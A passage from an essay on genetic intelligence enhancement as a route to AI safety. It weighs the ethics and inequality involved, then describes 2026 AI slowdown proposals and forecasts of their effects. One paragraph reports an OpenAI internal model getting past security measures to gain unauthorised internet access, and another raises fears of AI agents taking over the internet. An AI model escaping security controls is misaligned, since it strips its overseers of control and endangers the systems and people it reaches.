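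Children created to solve a particular problem would have plans made for them by their parents or government before they were born, and might be pressured to comply. Benson-Tilsen's own list of dangers includes parents who enlist their children in a cause, and regimes that force people to use enhancement and then to do AI research. A decent programme would have to let the children choose other careers, such as music or dentistry, so it would need to raise more children or accept fewer alignment researchers.

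In the twentieth century, American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenics laws. Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000 and went on to murder disabled people. Defenders of genetic enhancement distinguish these crimes from voluntary choices by parents. The distinction is important, but an emergency programme would make it harder to maintain. A government that believed human survival depended on producing enough gifted children by a deadline would have a powerful motive to pressure people to take part. Even voluntary enhancement could lead people to respect those with intellectual disabilities less.

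Critics also fear that the rich would become a separate, cleverer class. A participant in the discussion of *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* replied that the technology would spread gradually and visibly, giving other people time to gain access. The participant expected a broad range of abilities rather than separate groups, because parents would want different amounts of enhancement and the genes usable so far explain only about a fifth of the differences in IQ. The participant admitted that the argument might need numbers to be very convincing.

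The numbers support it only for weak enhancement. If enhancement adds 7 points, a randomly chosen enhanced person scores higher than a randomly chosen unenhanced one about 63% of the time. If it adds 50 points, that rises to over 99%, and the two groups would hardly overlap. The same participant thought the technology should eventually be inexpensive, and another suggested making it a public good. Public funding would help poorer families, but not anyone already born.

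Slow adoption of enhancement gives society time to make access more equal, but it delays the arrival of enough enhanced people to help make AI safe.

### What companies and governments did in 2026

In September, Dario Amodei (2026) called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He heads Anthropic, one of the companies he wanted to slow down. He was worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He was also worried about the attack on Hugging Face, and thought that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

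Amodei had seen little point in the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023, because the models of that time could barely act on their own, and studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought current models could teach researchers much more, and that "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed independent evaluators inside every leading company, then coordination within democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments, but he did not propose to stop training models.

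OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models the same month, after an internal model got past security measures and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI said the pause hurt its competitive position. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence also encouraged companies to accept outside evaluators, and the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. International agreement to slow down is much harder to reach. One expert told the broadcaster CNA that it could be harder than negotiating the Cold War nuclear treaties (CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026)).

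On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and outlined a possible US law. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and evaluators would have nearly the same access as employees. Regulators could block dangerous models. For the first 60 to 90 days, companies could not use a much more capable model to improve its successors, except for safety work. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that, rather than cap computing power, he preferred to block models that crossed certain capability thresholds without matching safety improvements, but he gave no values for the thresholds.

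Anthropic also took some steps without waiting for a law. It postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued and that Amodei promised to extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion from its stock-market listing less than two weeks earlier, so new investors had a stake in how fast it moved.

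The same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The company's leaders wanted safeguards in place before systems crossed each successive threshold. If enhancement made people more capable, a relative limit would rise, and companies could build more capable AI.

Critics thought these plans were too weak. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed several of Amodei's principles but said that the companies had not given evaluators all the access they had promised. Amodei had called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.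 Mowshowitz wanted him to say whether a pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined.

In early December, the American plans for a mandatory slowdown or a ban were still proposals. The delays already in place were voluntary, and Amodei presented Anthropic's measures as experiments.

### The delay that enhancement needs

Forecasters expect the measures to have small effects. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Eli Lifland, 2026) estimates how long the measures would delay two of the AI Futures Project's milestones. The estimates are medians from the group's model and are very uncertain. They assume that each waiting period applies throughout the rapid phase of AI progress.

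| Waiting period | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to top-expert-dominating AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, as Anthropic has adopted | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposes | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

In the model, the six-week training delay had an effect of only two or three days, though Lifland thought this estimate slightly too low. Research on better methods would continue during the delay.

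Genetic enhancement would take much longer. A participant in the discussion of *HIA and X-risk part 2* thought that spending between $200 million and $1 billion might make strong genetic enhancement technically possible within 5 or 10 years. If a method were ready in 2031 and the first children began research at 20 to 25, that would be in the early or middle 2050s. Another participant guessed that genetic enhancement would take about 50 years, because scientists would want to see one cautiously modified generation reach adulthood before attempting larger changes.

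If general AI would otherwise arrive around 2030, even the faster schedule for embryo methods requires a delay of more than 20 years. Five months is about 2% of that. If general AI would arrive around 2050, a few years' delay would be enough, so an extra year or two could help. The people most alarmed by recent progress therefore have the least reason to expect a short slowdown to give embryo methods enough time. An adult treatment could fit a shorter pause, but only if scientists found one that produced a large gain.

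Amodei wants extra time because he thinks researchers could use a year or two to study current models and improve alignment, without waiting for enhanced people. Lifland wants the slowdown to last many years, and thinks this would probably need an agreement with China because the American lead is much too short. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, then try to negotiate. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as the American lead allowed.

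A delay of decades would be much harder to maintain than one of a few years. Nielsen points out that a few years after a system leads the field, small teams can often outperform it with far fewer resources. If the computing power a dollar buys rose by 30% a year, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1.4 million after 25 years, even if nobody improved the software. Inspectors could begin by watching a few large data centres, but they might have to watch thousands of small laboratories by the time the first enhanced children grew up and started work.
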